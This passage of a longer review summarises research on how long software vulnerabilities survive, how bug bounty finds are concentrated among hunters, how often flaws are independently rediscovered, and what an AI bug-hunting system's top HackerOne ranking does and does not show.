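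Alexopoulos and colleagues then applied the method to 11 well-known projects written mainly in C and C++. Vulnerabilities had survived for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, had the shortest average at 758 days. The average was 2,602 days for OpenSSL and 3,169 days for tcpdump, a network analysis tool.

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve, except for the few longest ones, so a flaw was about as likely to be found in a given year whether it was new or had already been there for five years. Of the flaws that people would eventually find, they found roughly a fifth of those remaining each year. Half were found within 1,041 days, but about 9% would remain after ten years.

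The curve does not fall steeply at first and then flatten, as it would if publication brought a crowd of readers who quickly found most flaws and left only the hard ones. However, bugs that developers fix before the next release often never enter public vulnerability lists, so early reviewers may have caught many that the study could not count. The study also misses flaws that nobody has found yet, so the true lifetimes are longer than these figures suggest.

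Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, extended the OpenBSD research to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. They found much shorter lifetimes, mainly because they dated each flaw from the most recent of the traced changes. For example, one OpenBSD fix removed a 64-line function, with 63 lines from release 6.2 and one from release 4.5. Dating the flaw from release 6.2 instead of 4.5 shortens its life by 17 releases, or about eight and a half years.

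| Source | Software | Vulnerabilities | Typical lifetime | Starting date used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD, code from before May 1998 | 87 | Median of at least 961 days | Earliest possible, if in doubt |
| *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* | curl | 30 | Average of 2,100 days | Project's own records |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 11 projects | 5,436 | Average of 1,501 days, median of 1,078 | Weighted average of traced changes |
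| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD | 263 | Median of 477 days | Most recent traced change |
| Shi and colleagues | Firefox | 1,630 | Median of 308 days | Most recent traced change |

Firefox's vulnerabilities were found sooner than OpenBSD's. Firefox also has far more users and a much larger developer community, and Shi and colleagues suggested that the larger community might be one reason. The comparison is slightly biased against OpenBSD, though, because the Firefox data cover only nine years and count any older flaw as if it had begun in 2011. This limits the measured lifetime of a Firefox vulnerability to nine years, compared with 22 for OpenBSD. Firefox also had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code, so finding them sooner did not make it the safer program.

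### Are lifetimes falling?

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed rose by about 43 days per year overall. Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server showed clear increases. Four other projects appeared to show increases too, but had less data. The remaining four, including Firefox, had no particular trend.

This does not necessarily mean that people are getting worse at finding flaws. A flaw in code from 1998 is one year old if found in 1999 and seven years old if found in 2005, so the flaws found in a project's old code get older as the project ages, even if the search never slows down.

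Another, more optimistic explanation is that developers now introduce fewer flaws than they fix, so more of the remaining ones are old. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought this would change the shape of the curve by reducing the share of young flaws. The curve stretched but kept its shape, which made them lean towards the pessimistic explanation that new flaws arrive at least as fast as old ones disappear. However, they also found that vulnerable code was younger on average than code in general, and that the gap was widening in some projects, such as Chromium. Some of the oldest code may therefore be running out of flaws.

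OpenBSD provides better evidence that flaws can run out. Ozment and Schechter looked only at vulnerabilities already in the code in May 1998, so newly introduced flaws could not obscure a decline in old ones. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of them by the end, which would leave around 40 undiscovered. Eric Rescorla had earlier found no convincing decline in reports for three of the four operating systems he examined.

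Yet people took more than two and a half years to find even the first half of those old flaws. By then, OpenBSD's developers had already carried out an extensive security audit and repaired many vulnerabilities without announcing them. That small, dedicated team had presumably missed most of the 87 flaws that came to light later, which outsiders and later developers found over several years.

The decline in reports is limited evidence because, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledged, reports do not record how many people examined the software, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD's old code around 2002. Shi and colleagues found that the number of known vulnerabilities per line in OpenBSD continued to fall until 2020, but their figures do not account for search effort either. They also found no clear evidence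 that newly written code was becoming safer.

More searching can make vulnerability lifetimes look longer for a while, because it uncovers old vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the spread of modern fuzzers from about 2016 to produce a burst of very old discoveries, then a sharp fall in lifetimes as fuzzers caught new mistakes quickly. They compared memory errors in Linux, which fuzzers are good at finding, with other kinds of vulnerability. Neither the burst nor the fall appeared, and the two groups had similar trends.

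One reason may be that the vulnerability lists leave out most of what fuzzers find. One fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs, most of which were never listed. Another is that fuzzing a piece of code once does not find all its flaws. Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of vulnerabilities in Linux's USB code in 2017. He found more when he resumed the work in 2019, and other researchers then found others with a different fuzzer. Two of the longest-lived flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined were USB flaws, about 13 years old, that syzkaller had discovered. A new search method found flaws in the same code that earlier searches had missed, as one would expect if having searchers who complement each other matters more than the number of searchers.

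Security reports to curl also increased when, as far as Stenberg could tell, more people started paying attention. The project received twice as many in 2014 as in 2013, and those two years accounted for half of all the reports it had ever received, although the code had grown at a fairly steady rate. He could not tell whether more people were reading the code or users had become more likely to see the security implications of a problem. The average age of the flaws was still rising, though more slowly than the age of the project.

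## How concentrated are bug bounty finds among top hunters?

Records of when a flaw was introduced and fixed rarely show how many people looked for it or who found it. Bug bounty records show more because they credit each find to a particular account. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders, called hunters, for valid reports of vulnerabilities. Google, Microsoft and other large companies run their own programmes. Many smaller organisations advertise theirs on platforms such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which host programmes for many clients.

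Most studies of bug bounty programmes have found that a few hunters make many finds each, while many others make only one or two. The studies disagree about how concentrated the finds are, partly because they count different things and partly because bounty records have large gaps.

### What bounty records omit

When a hunter reports a flaw, the organisation's staff check whether it is genuine, how serious it is and whether they already know about it. Generally, only the first valid report of a flaw earns money (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017, *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*), and later ones count as duplicates. If twelve hunters find the same flaw in one week, only the first to report it is paid and appears in the record.

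This rule can make the ability to find flaws look rarer than it is. Suppose a full-time hunter searches every new programme on the morning it opens and reports all the easy flaws, which dozens of slower people might have reported by the weekend. Only that hunter would get credit for them, although the programme would have lost little without that person.

Unsuccessful hunters are also missing. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that most newcomers to Google's main programme never find a valid bug. HackerOne has advertised more than 300,000 sign-ups, but Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) points out that this includes dead accounts and people who never find anything. Whether a study counts such people greatly affects how concentrated the finds appear. If a programme lists 100 successful hunters and the best 20 made 60% of the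 finds, those 20 are the top 20%. If another 900 people searched and found nothing, the same 20 are the top 2% of those who tried.

The records also don't show how long anyone worked. A hunter with 40 finds from 2,000 hours of searching and a hunter with one find from 50 hours are equally productive, but the first looks 40 times better on a leaderboard. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that they would have liked data on time spent. Without it, nobody can tell how much of a top hunter's lead comes from skill and how much from hours.

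Finally, much of the activity is private. Maillart and colleagues collected reward data from 35 public HackerOne programmes, but another 45 public ones hid their reward details, and the platform did not disclose how many private ones it ran. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) covers 124,172 publicly listed HackerOne reports from 2014 to 2021, only about a fifth of the platform's total, and only 19% of those listed showed a cash payment. Private programmes tend to invite hunters with good reputations, so leaving these programmes out probably hides a larger share of top hunters' finds than of other hunters' finds.

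### How uneven are the finds?

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), one of the earliest studies, covered three years of the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Chrome paid 501 bounties totalling about $580,000, and Firefox paid 190 totalling about $570,000. The typical recipient in either programme had earned a single reward. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Other people, including the browsers' own developers, found the rest.

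*An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) examined Wooyun, then the main Chinese site for reporting flaws in websites. Over three and a half years, 3,254 white hats (hackers who report flaws instead of exploiting them) sent Wooyun 16,446 reports, an average of about five each. Wooyun did not pay them, according to *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (Schaffhauser, 2015).

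The study most favourable to the crowd is covered in Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, which put the top contributors' share at only 2–4% of all reports. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people counted as top contributors. If ten people sent 4% of the reports, they averaged about 66 each, or 13 times the overall average. Zhao and colleagues concluded that more participation brings more variety, and that both help a community find more flaws.

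A second study by Zhao and others, in 2015, covered both Wooyun and HackerOne. According to Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, more than half of the hackers sent only one report, while the top 100 averaged 147. The two results are compatible because the few most productive hackers can account for a small share of all reports even when the top 100 together account for a large one.

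Hata and colleagues collected names from the public halls of fame of 82 programmes and matched accounts by hand, because the same person often used slightly different names on different sites. After excluding teams such as companies and laboratories, they had 2,504 hunters. The top 20%, about 500 people, had earned 64% of the bounties, while about 60% of hunters had earned only one bounty. Hata and colleagues stressed that the other 36% was a large amount and that programmes should keep attracting new people.

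The research that most supports the case for elite researchers is "Fixing a Hole", a book chapter by Ryan Ellis, Keman Huang and three colleagues. Facebook funded the work, which the press described as MIT research. It covered 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's own programme over 45 months. Trail of Bits, a company that sells security audits, used it to argue that firms should hire consultants instead of running bounties. According to the figures Trail of Bits quotes, the 7% of hunters with ten or more paid bugs had 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total, and the other 93% had 2,523.

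Automation can make finds even more uneven. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) studied Open Bug Bounty, a volunteer platform where people report flaws in any website without a guaranteed payment. Its 703 hunters had reported 158,794 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them cross-site scripting. The median hunter had reported ten, the average was 226, and the most productive hunter had reported more than 23,000. Ruohonen and Allodi argued that hunters must have used automated scanners because nobody could have found so many by hand.

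| Source | Data | How the finds were shared |
|---|---|---|
| Finifter and colleagues | Chrome and Firefox, 691 bounties | Typical recipient earned one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Wooyun, 3,254 hunters, 16,446 reports | Top contributors sent 2–4%, according to Dark Reading |
| Hata and colleagues | 82 programmes, 2,504 hunters | Top 20% earned 64%; about 60% earned only one |
| "Fixing a Hole", as reported by Trail of Bits | 61 HackerOne programmes and Facebook, 4,145 bounties | Top 7% earned 39% |
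| Ruohonen and Allodi | Open Bug Bounty, 703 hunters, 158,794 flaws | Top hunter reported over 14%; 19% of hunters reported only one |
| Walshe and Simpson | HackerOne up to January 2019, almost 72,000 reports | Top 100 sent about 57%; top five sent almost 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Google, 2023–24, 487 hunters, 957 flaws | Average of about two per hunter |

The last column mixes different measures, so its rows can't be ranked against each other. The HackerOne figure looks extreme mainly because 100 people are a tiny fraction of everyone on the platform. Google's average of two may understate the concentration because Wang and colleagues left out flaws from grants and special events, which Google often aimed at top researchers.

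Wooyun is the outlier. Its lack of payment may have discouraged full-time hunters, although Open Bug Bounty didn't guarantee payment either and its finds were very uneven. That unevenness is probably due to Open Bug Bounty's narrow scope, because a scanner that can detect one kind of flaw can search millions of websites for it.

### Does a bigger crowd find more?

Maillart and colleagues used data up to February 2016 from 35 HackerOne programmes to estimate how finds depend on the number of hunters, how they are spread among hunters and how they change over time.

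They found that the number of finds grew as the number of hunters to the power of 1.10. A programme with twice as many hunters as another would have about 2.14 times as many finds. With ten times as many hunters, it would have about 12.6 times as many, or 26% more per hunter. If hunters mostly duplicated one another's work, the exponent would be well below 1, because each newcomer would add less than the one before.

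This estimate is weaker support for the crowd than it seems, because hunters do not join programmes at random. They prefer famous companies, generous rewards and software in which they expect to find something. A programme with many flaws will therefore have many hunters and many finds, even if each additional hunter contributes little. The same paper found that programmes with more popular websites and higher rewards generally received more reports. The estimate also comes from comparing different programmes, so it can't show what would happen if one programme doubled its hunters.

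The data consist of rewards, so the hunter count seems to include only people who earned at least one. If so, each extra hunter adds at least one find, and the number of finds can hardly grow much more slowly than the number of hunters. The count would also leave out people who found only duplicates, and duplicates are the best evidence of crowding.

A result slightly above 1 may also reflect a few exceptional people. If prolific hunters are rare, a programme with 20 hunters may well have none, while one with 500 probably has several. The larger programme would then tend to have more finds per hunter, even if no hunter benefited from the others' presence.

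Maillart and colleagues also estimated how rare prolific hunters are. The chance that a hunter made more than x finds in a programme roughly followed a power law, falling as 1 divided by x to the power of 1.63, which is called the tail exponent. Each time x doubles, the number of hunters who exceed it falls by about two thirds. If the law held from one find upwards, about 23 in every 1,000 hunters would make more than ten finds, and two or three would make more than 40. A lower exponent would mean a larger share of hunters with very many finds.

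Beyond some number of finds, hunters become scarcer than the power law predicts, and Maillart and colleagues concluded from this that each hunter can find only a limited number of flaws in one programme. The paper gives this cut-off as about 40 finds in the text but about 400 in a figure caption. A limit of 40 would prevent anyone from dominating a large programme, while a limit of 400 would exceed the total finds in most programmes, since only nine of the 35 had 90 or more.

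The rate of finds fell after a programme's launch, roughly as time to the power of −0.4. A typical programme received about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. But Twitter's rate was almost constant, and the Russian social network VKontakte had its busiest period months after launch.

The decline could mean that flaws were running out, but hunters were also leaving. For each new programme that opened on HackerOne in a given month, existing ones received 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports that month, depending on the statistical model. Hunters moved because they could expect to do better across several programmes than in one. Maillart and colleagues calculated a hunter's expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of finds by the total reward for that many. Within a single programme, the expected payoff at the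 tenth find was about a third of its value at the first, but across all programmes together it was about 1.5 times its value at the first. The calculation leaves out the effort of searching, which the data did not record.

### What share does the power law predict?

In a pure power law with tail exponent a, the top fraction p of hunters holds p^(1 − 1/a) of the finds. With a tail exponent of 1.63, 1 − 1/a is 0.387, so the top 20% of hunters hold 0.20^0.387, or about 54%, of the finds, and the top 1% hold 0.01^0.387, or about 17%.

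Hata and colleagues' figure for the top 20% of hunters, 64%, is higher than Maillart and colleagues'. One explanation is that Maillart and colleagues counted each hunter's finds separately in each programme, while Hata and colleagues added up each person's bounties across programmes. Someone with ten finds in each of five programmes counts as five hunters with ten finds each under the first method, but as one hunter with 50 under the second. Adding across programmes raises the busiest hunters' totals but hardly affects hunters with a single find.

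The fit is also rough because a power law describes the most prolific hunters better than those at the bottom of the curve, where most hunters are. The formula also treats finds as continuous, although they come in whole numbers. Small changes in the exponent can noticeably change the estimated shares. An exponent of about 1.38 would give the top 20% of hunters the 64% share of finds in Hata and colleagues' data, but it would also raise the top 1%'s share from 17% to 28%.

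The cut-off, by contrast, lowers the top 1%'s share, because part of the 17% belongs to hypothetical hunters with thousands of finds in a single programme. If nobody can exceed 400 finds, the share falls to about 15%, and if nobody can exceed 40, to between 9% and 10%. In the data from "Fixing a Hole", the top 1% of HackerOne hunters were six people with 161 bounties, and the top 1% on Facebook were seven people with 274. Together they held about 10% of the total. That is closer to the result for the cut-off of 40, but it is not a clean test because the chapter counted HackerOne hunters across programmes.

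A power law may not be the right curve. On Open Bug Bounty, Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal curve, which has fewer extreme values, fitted slightly better. They concluded that adding hunters was unlikely to increase the number of finds by much, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Maillart and colleagues thought it would. Both sides inferred the effect of extra hunters from data in which nobody had controlled the number of hunters.

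### Specialists and roaming hunters

Hunters with the same number of finds may have made them in quite different ways. Hata and colleagues analysed the 826 hunters who had earned bounties in more than one programme, using a statistical method that describes each person as a mixture of a few extreme types. The first type was not very active. The second concentrated on Chromium and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and sometimes GitHub. The third worked across many programmes but avoided the two browser projects. Most of the active hunters were closer to the third type than to the second.

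Hata and colleagues then tried to contact the active hunters of both types. They could find only nine email addresses and got seven replies, three from specialists and four from roaming hunters. The roaming hunters spent at most half a day finding and reporting a bug, while the specialists typically took several days. The roaming hunters were mostly interested in the money. The specialists also wanted to make the products secure, help their users and gain a reputation, and they tended to use the products themselves.

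Seven replies are too few to tell how common these habits are, and part of the difference in time was computer time. When Hata and colleagues asked again, the specialists said they worked only several hours a week but left their computers running constantly.

Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the top of a leaderboard as a list of the best researchers. Browser programmes offered $500 to $100,000 per flaw, compared with $25 to $15,000 for websites and mobile apps. A specialist who finds four serious browser flaws in a year may be a stronger researcher than someone who reports 100 minor website flaws, but would rank far lower by count. On Bugcrowd, the top ten hunters had contributed to an average of 118 programmes each, according to Walshe and Simpson.

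Hunters may have moved between companies less as the platforms matured. Wachs calculated the number of reports per company for each HackerOne hunter with at least two reports in a given year. The average rose from between two and three in the early years to nearly four in 2020 and 2021. He suggested that hunters try several companies, then stay with those that treat them well, and that newcomers can find suitable companies sooner because they can see how others have fared.

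### Severity and money

A count of finds gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Companies pay more for serious flaws, as Walshe and Simpson's figures for the 3,000 most recent publicly disclosed HackerOne reports show. Multiplying each group's share of reports by its average payment gives a rough idea of where the money went.

| Severity | Share of reports | Average payment | Approximate share of money |
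|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8.5% | $7,924 | 45% |
| High | 19.6% | $2,610 | 34% |
| Medium | 33.5% | $786 | 17% |
| Low | 28.8% | $225 | 4% |
| None | 9.6% | $0 | 0% |

About 28% of the reports accounted for nearly 80% of the money. The average reward for critical flaws is uncertain, and their share of the money could be anywhere from a quarter to more than half. But a hunter with one average critical flaw clearly earns far more than a hunter with 20 low-severity ones, so rewards could be more or less concentrated than finds, depending on whether the hunters who find the most flaws also find the most severe ones.

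"Fixing a Hole" suggests that the most prolific hunters also find the most critical and valuable bugs. Trail of Bits and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* both summarise the research this way, and Trail of Bits adds that the top 1% had worked in nearly five programmes on average. On Wooyun, however, less active hackers also sent in high-quality reports, and Zhao and colleagues thought the community as a whole mattered more than a few experts. On Open Bug Bounty, the most productive hunters reported almost all of the flaws on websites too obscure to have a popularity ranking, which is what one would expect if they were running scanners. High counts are probably a better sign of quality where staff judge each report and pay by severity than where hunters can submit thousands of similar flaws.

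Google's data provide a more direct test, because the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important services from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Reports of flaws in these services rose from one every three months to more than three a month, while total finds rose by only about 13 a month. When Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October 2024, the increase in total finds disappeared but the increase in the most valuable finds remained.

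The elasticity of finds is the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in the average payment. For flaws in the most important services, finds rose by 900% and the average payment by 124%, so the elasticity was about 7. For all flaws it was about 0.2, meaning that doubling rewards would produce only about 20% more finds. The estimate of 7 is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 32, because it is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after.

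Higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, but did not noticeably increase the total number of newcomers. Established hunters also found more of the most valuable flaws than before. Wang and colleagues suggested that most hunters are "incidental" and report problems they come across in other work, so extra money hardly affects them, while a minority are professionals who choose their targets partly by what they pay. This explanation fits the pattern of rewards, but the researchers could not test it directly because they had no information on hunters' backgrounds.

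Valuable finds seem to depend heavily on a small group of people, at least at Google. But money attracted new members to the group and changed what existing ones worked on, so a list of last year's top hunters may miss some of next year's.

Bounty records may also miss some of the strongest researchers. In "Fixing a Hole", the top 1% of hunters on Facebook made an average of about $34,000 a year from its programme, and the top 1% on HackerOne made less than $17,000. Trail of Bits guessed that many of these hunters were security professionals earning extra money. A researcher who could earn a high salary had little financial reason to hunt full time. Brokers who buy and resell exploits offer far more than bounty programmes for the few kinds of flaw they want, according to Wang and colleagues. Sales to brokers do not appear on any public leaderboard.

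### AI systems on the leaderboards

Hunters used automation long before AI models could read code well, as the 23,000 reports from one account on Open Bug Bounty show. Some of the researchers behind "Fixing a Hole" had also modeled the market for flaws. They concluded, according to the technology news site eWeek, that "many eyes" can eliminate only so many bugs, after which defenders need automated tools to find flaws efficiently.

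In June 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard after submitting about 1,060 reports. XBOW said the system found the flaws by itself, but that its staff reviewed the reports before sending them, to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools. For comparison, the five most prolific accounts in Walshe and Simpson's data averaged about 1,400 reports each over roughly the platform's first five years.

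The announcement shows that an AI system can compete with human hunters on volume, but it is weaker evidence that the system was as skilled as the best of them. HackerOne ranks accounts by reputation, which depends largely on how many valid reports they submit, so a system that finds many moderately serious flaws can outrank someone who finds a few very difficult ones. The company behind the system also had staff to check its results, which most hunters do not have.

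None of the studies of individual hunters properly covers the arrival of AI bug-hunting tools. Wachs's data end in 2021. Wang and colleagues' main data end in December 2024, and they described the data as a record of human effort from before these tools came out. They expected the economics of bounties to shift dramatically in the following years and recommended repeating their analysis. A repeat study would need to separate AI accounts from human ones, which is difficult when many people use AI tools for part of their work.

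AI companies' finds would also need a different measure of concentration. A company can run its search thousands of times, where each run is one complete attempt to audit a piece of code and may be no better than the work of an ordinary hunter. If one run in a hundred finds a new flaw, 10,000 runs will find 100 flaws. The leaderboard will credit all of them to one account, whose record will look like that of a single outstanding researcher. To tell the two apart, readers would need to know how many runs the company made and how many found nothing.

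## Do top researchers find flaws that the crowd misses?

Bounty records don't show whether a crowd could do without its best members, because they list the flaws a top hunter found but not whether other people would soon have found them.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each report ten flaws in a year. Other hunters would have found all of Ana's within a month, but none of Ben's within ten years. Ana is interchangeable with the other hunters, because the company would have fixed the same flaws at most a month later without her. Ben's work complements theirs, because his ten flaws would otherwise have stayed open to any attacker as good as he is.

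Nobody can observe which flaws would have gone unfound without a particular researcher, so researchers study rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone has already found. Frequent rediscovery would suggest that most finders report flaws someone else would have found anyway. Rare rediscovery is harder to interpret. A flaw may have only one finder because it is very hard to spot, because few people were looking, or because the software has so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one.

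### Why a new tester finds new bugs

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) gives the main theoretical reason to expect searchers to complement one another. It uses mathematics from thermodynamics and concerns ordinary software testing and all kinds of bugs.

The model starts with a single bug that makes a program fail on a share E of random tests. If programmers fix the bug as soon as a test triggers it, its chance of surviving t tests is e^(−Et). After 1,000 tests, a bug that affects one test in 100 has about one chance in 22,000 of remaining, while a bug that affects one test in a million has a 99.9% chance.

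Some bugs in a large program are triggered more often than others, and testing usually removes those early. Brady and colleagues added up the survival curves of the individual bugs and found that the chance of the next test failing after t tests falls only as k/t, where k is roughly constant for a given program and kind of testing. The total number of bugs removed therefore grows with the logarithm of t, so going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 removes about as many as going from 100 to 1,000. An earlier review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems found the same slow improvement.

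These diminishing returns apply to one tester, or to several who test in the same way. Real testers concentrate on the parts of a program they know. Someone who runs t tests on one tenth of a program tests that tenth as thoroughly as 10t tests spread evenly across the whole program would, but leaves the rest untested. A bug that shows up in one in a million of one tester's tests might show up in one in 100 of a colleague's.

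Brady and colleagues wrote from their own experience of software development that when "tested" software passes to another tester, important bugs often turn up quite quickly. They advised companies to have testers work in parallel instead of one after another, because each would then find bugs more often. They also proved that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests applied, which they called a version of Murphy's law. The remaining bugs may appear when people start using the program differently, as attackers do on purpose.

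In the model, a second tester finds new bugs because her tests are different, and testers do not differ in skill. The model therefore supports hiring more people with different habits at least as much as hiring one exceptional person. Brady and colleagues checked the k/t curve against measurements but did not compare what individual testers found.

Maillart and colleagues applied the idea to bug bounties by treating each hunter's skills and mindset as a distinct environment for the software. They found that each hunter discovers a limited number of flaws in a programme, and took this as support for the theory. The support is weak, because hunters would also stop early if they got bored or saw better prospects elsewhere. Reward data also leave out duplicates, so they can't show how often two hunters found the same flaw.

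Whether hunters find different flaws also affects how a company should spend its money. In 2016 the taxi company Uber designed its bounty programme partly to pick out good hunters and hire them. Maillart and colleagues objected that this assumes a few good hunters can replace the rest. They recommended spending on newcomers rather than on keeping hunters who had already done well. That advice is right if newcomers find different flaws, which rediscovery data can help to test.

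### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla questioned whether anyone benefits when well-meaning researchers look for flaws. He argued that software contains so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as a researcher. A patch would then mostly tell attackers about a flaw they would not have found themselves.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws that more than one finder had discovered independently. The bulletins covered 288 flaws and credited a finder for 182 of them. Where Microsoft credited more than one, Ozment used the finders' own reports or wrote to them to learn whether they had worked separately. At least 14 of the 182 flaws (7.7%) had two or three independent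 finders.

The true rate was probably higher. Ozment could count a second report only if it reached Microsoft before the patch came out, usually within three months, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone. On the other hand, Microsoft may sometimes have combined two slightly different flaws into one. The gaps between reports ranged from about a week in some cases to roughly two years in another. In his dissertation, Ozment called the cases "strong anecdotal evidence" of independent rediscovery, which seems fair given that there were only 14.

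He suggested several reasons why two people might find the same flaw. They may use the same tools, or the part of a product that matters for security may be so small that everyone searches it. News also leads people to search the same software. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries after such libraries became a popular target. Heartbleed fits this pattern, since news of flaws in other encryption programs prompted both of its known finders to look. Someone who searches where others don't may therefore find many flaws that others miss without being more skilled.

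Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* (2017) used a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of them rated high or critical. At least two parties had independently reported 340 of the flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. Most rediscovered flaws had only two finders, but one had 11 duplicate reports.

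The first version of the paper overstated the rates for the two browsers by about three percentage points. Many duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated fuzzing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice, and Herr and colleagues removed these by hand. They still counted a flaw as rediscovered if both Google's fuzzer and an outsider found it, reasoning that attackers can run fuzzers too. This is reasonable for estimating risk, but it means some of the overlap is between a person and a machine.

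Rediscoveries were most frequent just after the first report, and more than 60% of those in Chrome and Android came within a month. Herr and colleagues could observe few rediscoveries after a patch came out, because people then have little reason to report the flaw again. Someone connected with OpenSSL told them that an open-source project might issue a patch within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

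OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate also reflects poor records. Its vulnerability page credits Neel Mehta with finding Heartbleed but not Codenomicon, so the data leave out one of the best-known rediscoveries in the field.

### A private stock of zero-days

People who report flaws may find different ones from people who keep them secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examined a secret stock of flaws. A private group of vulnerability researchers provided data on 207 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, and Ablon and Bogart checked how many had since become public through someone else's discovery.

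According to CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter of them stayed secret for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or more.

At a steady 5.7% a year, 56% of the flaws would have become public after 14 years. The observed figure is lower, possibly because some flaws were much harder to find than others, as Brady and colleagues' theory would suggest. But flaws added to the stock in 2010 or 2015 also had less time to be found.

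Herr and colleagues disputed RAND's rates. In their data, people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws after three months, at least ten times RAND's share. Herr and colleagues also noted that RAND had accurate dates for only 61% of its flaws, or about 127, and that nobody else could check its data.

Much of the gap probably comes from the different kinds of flaw. RAND's group had collected flaws that attackers could exploit, whereas a public bug tracker contains whatever people report, including flaws that are easy to find. Chrome also has an unusually large number of people and machines searching it. If RAND's sample resembles a capable government's stock, as Ablon and Bogart believed, a low rate is unsurprising.

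RAND also counted only discoveries that became public, so it would have recorded no rediscovery if a foreign intelligence agency had found one of the flaws and kept quiet. Hanno Böck, whose fuzzing experiment found Heartbleed in six hours, wrote on his blog that measuring the true rate would require access to all the zero-days found by everyone in the business. The 5.7% is better understood as the speed at which public searching caught up with one skilled group than as a measure of how much that group's stock overlapped with those of its rivals.

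On that reading, this result gives the strongest support of any here to the view that top researchers find flaws the crowd misses. After a year, bounty hunters, software makers and everyone else who publishes flaws had found only about one in 18 of the flaws the group had found. However, nobody knows how many people had searched the same code, and some of the flaws may have lasted because few people had looked.

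A leak provides a very small second sample. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues identified five serious flaws in the leak, one of which (20%) someone else had already used and the software's maker had patched. They warned against relying on this percentage because nobody outside the agency knew how many flaws it held in total.

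### Chromium and Firefox

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) used the largest sample, with 25,358 valid reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. It separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws that affected only development releases, which mostly testers and bug hunters use.

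| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside hunters who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average time to patch | 81 days | 12 days | 74 days | 103 days |

Chromium's stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside hunters as its development releases, and their flaws stayed unpatched about 6.5 times as long, yet people rediscovered those flaws only twice as often. Firefox's stable releases also had more hunters than its development releases, but their flaws had a lower rate of rediscovery, although they were patched somewhat sooner. Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because developers and testers have already removed many of the easy ones.

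The raw rates don't account for patching, so the paper also gives the daily chance of rediscovery among flaws that were still unpatched. That chance fell quickly in the first few days and then stayed low for a long time. This suggests a limited pool of flaws that several people find almost at once, and a larger group that may remain hidden for long periods. Hunters might instead have been saving flaws until a stable release to earn more, but Atefi and colleagues found no evidence that either programme paid more for flaws in stable releases.

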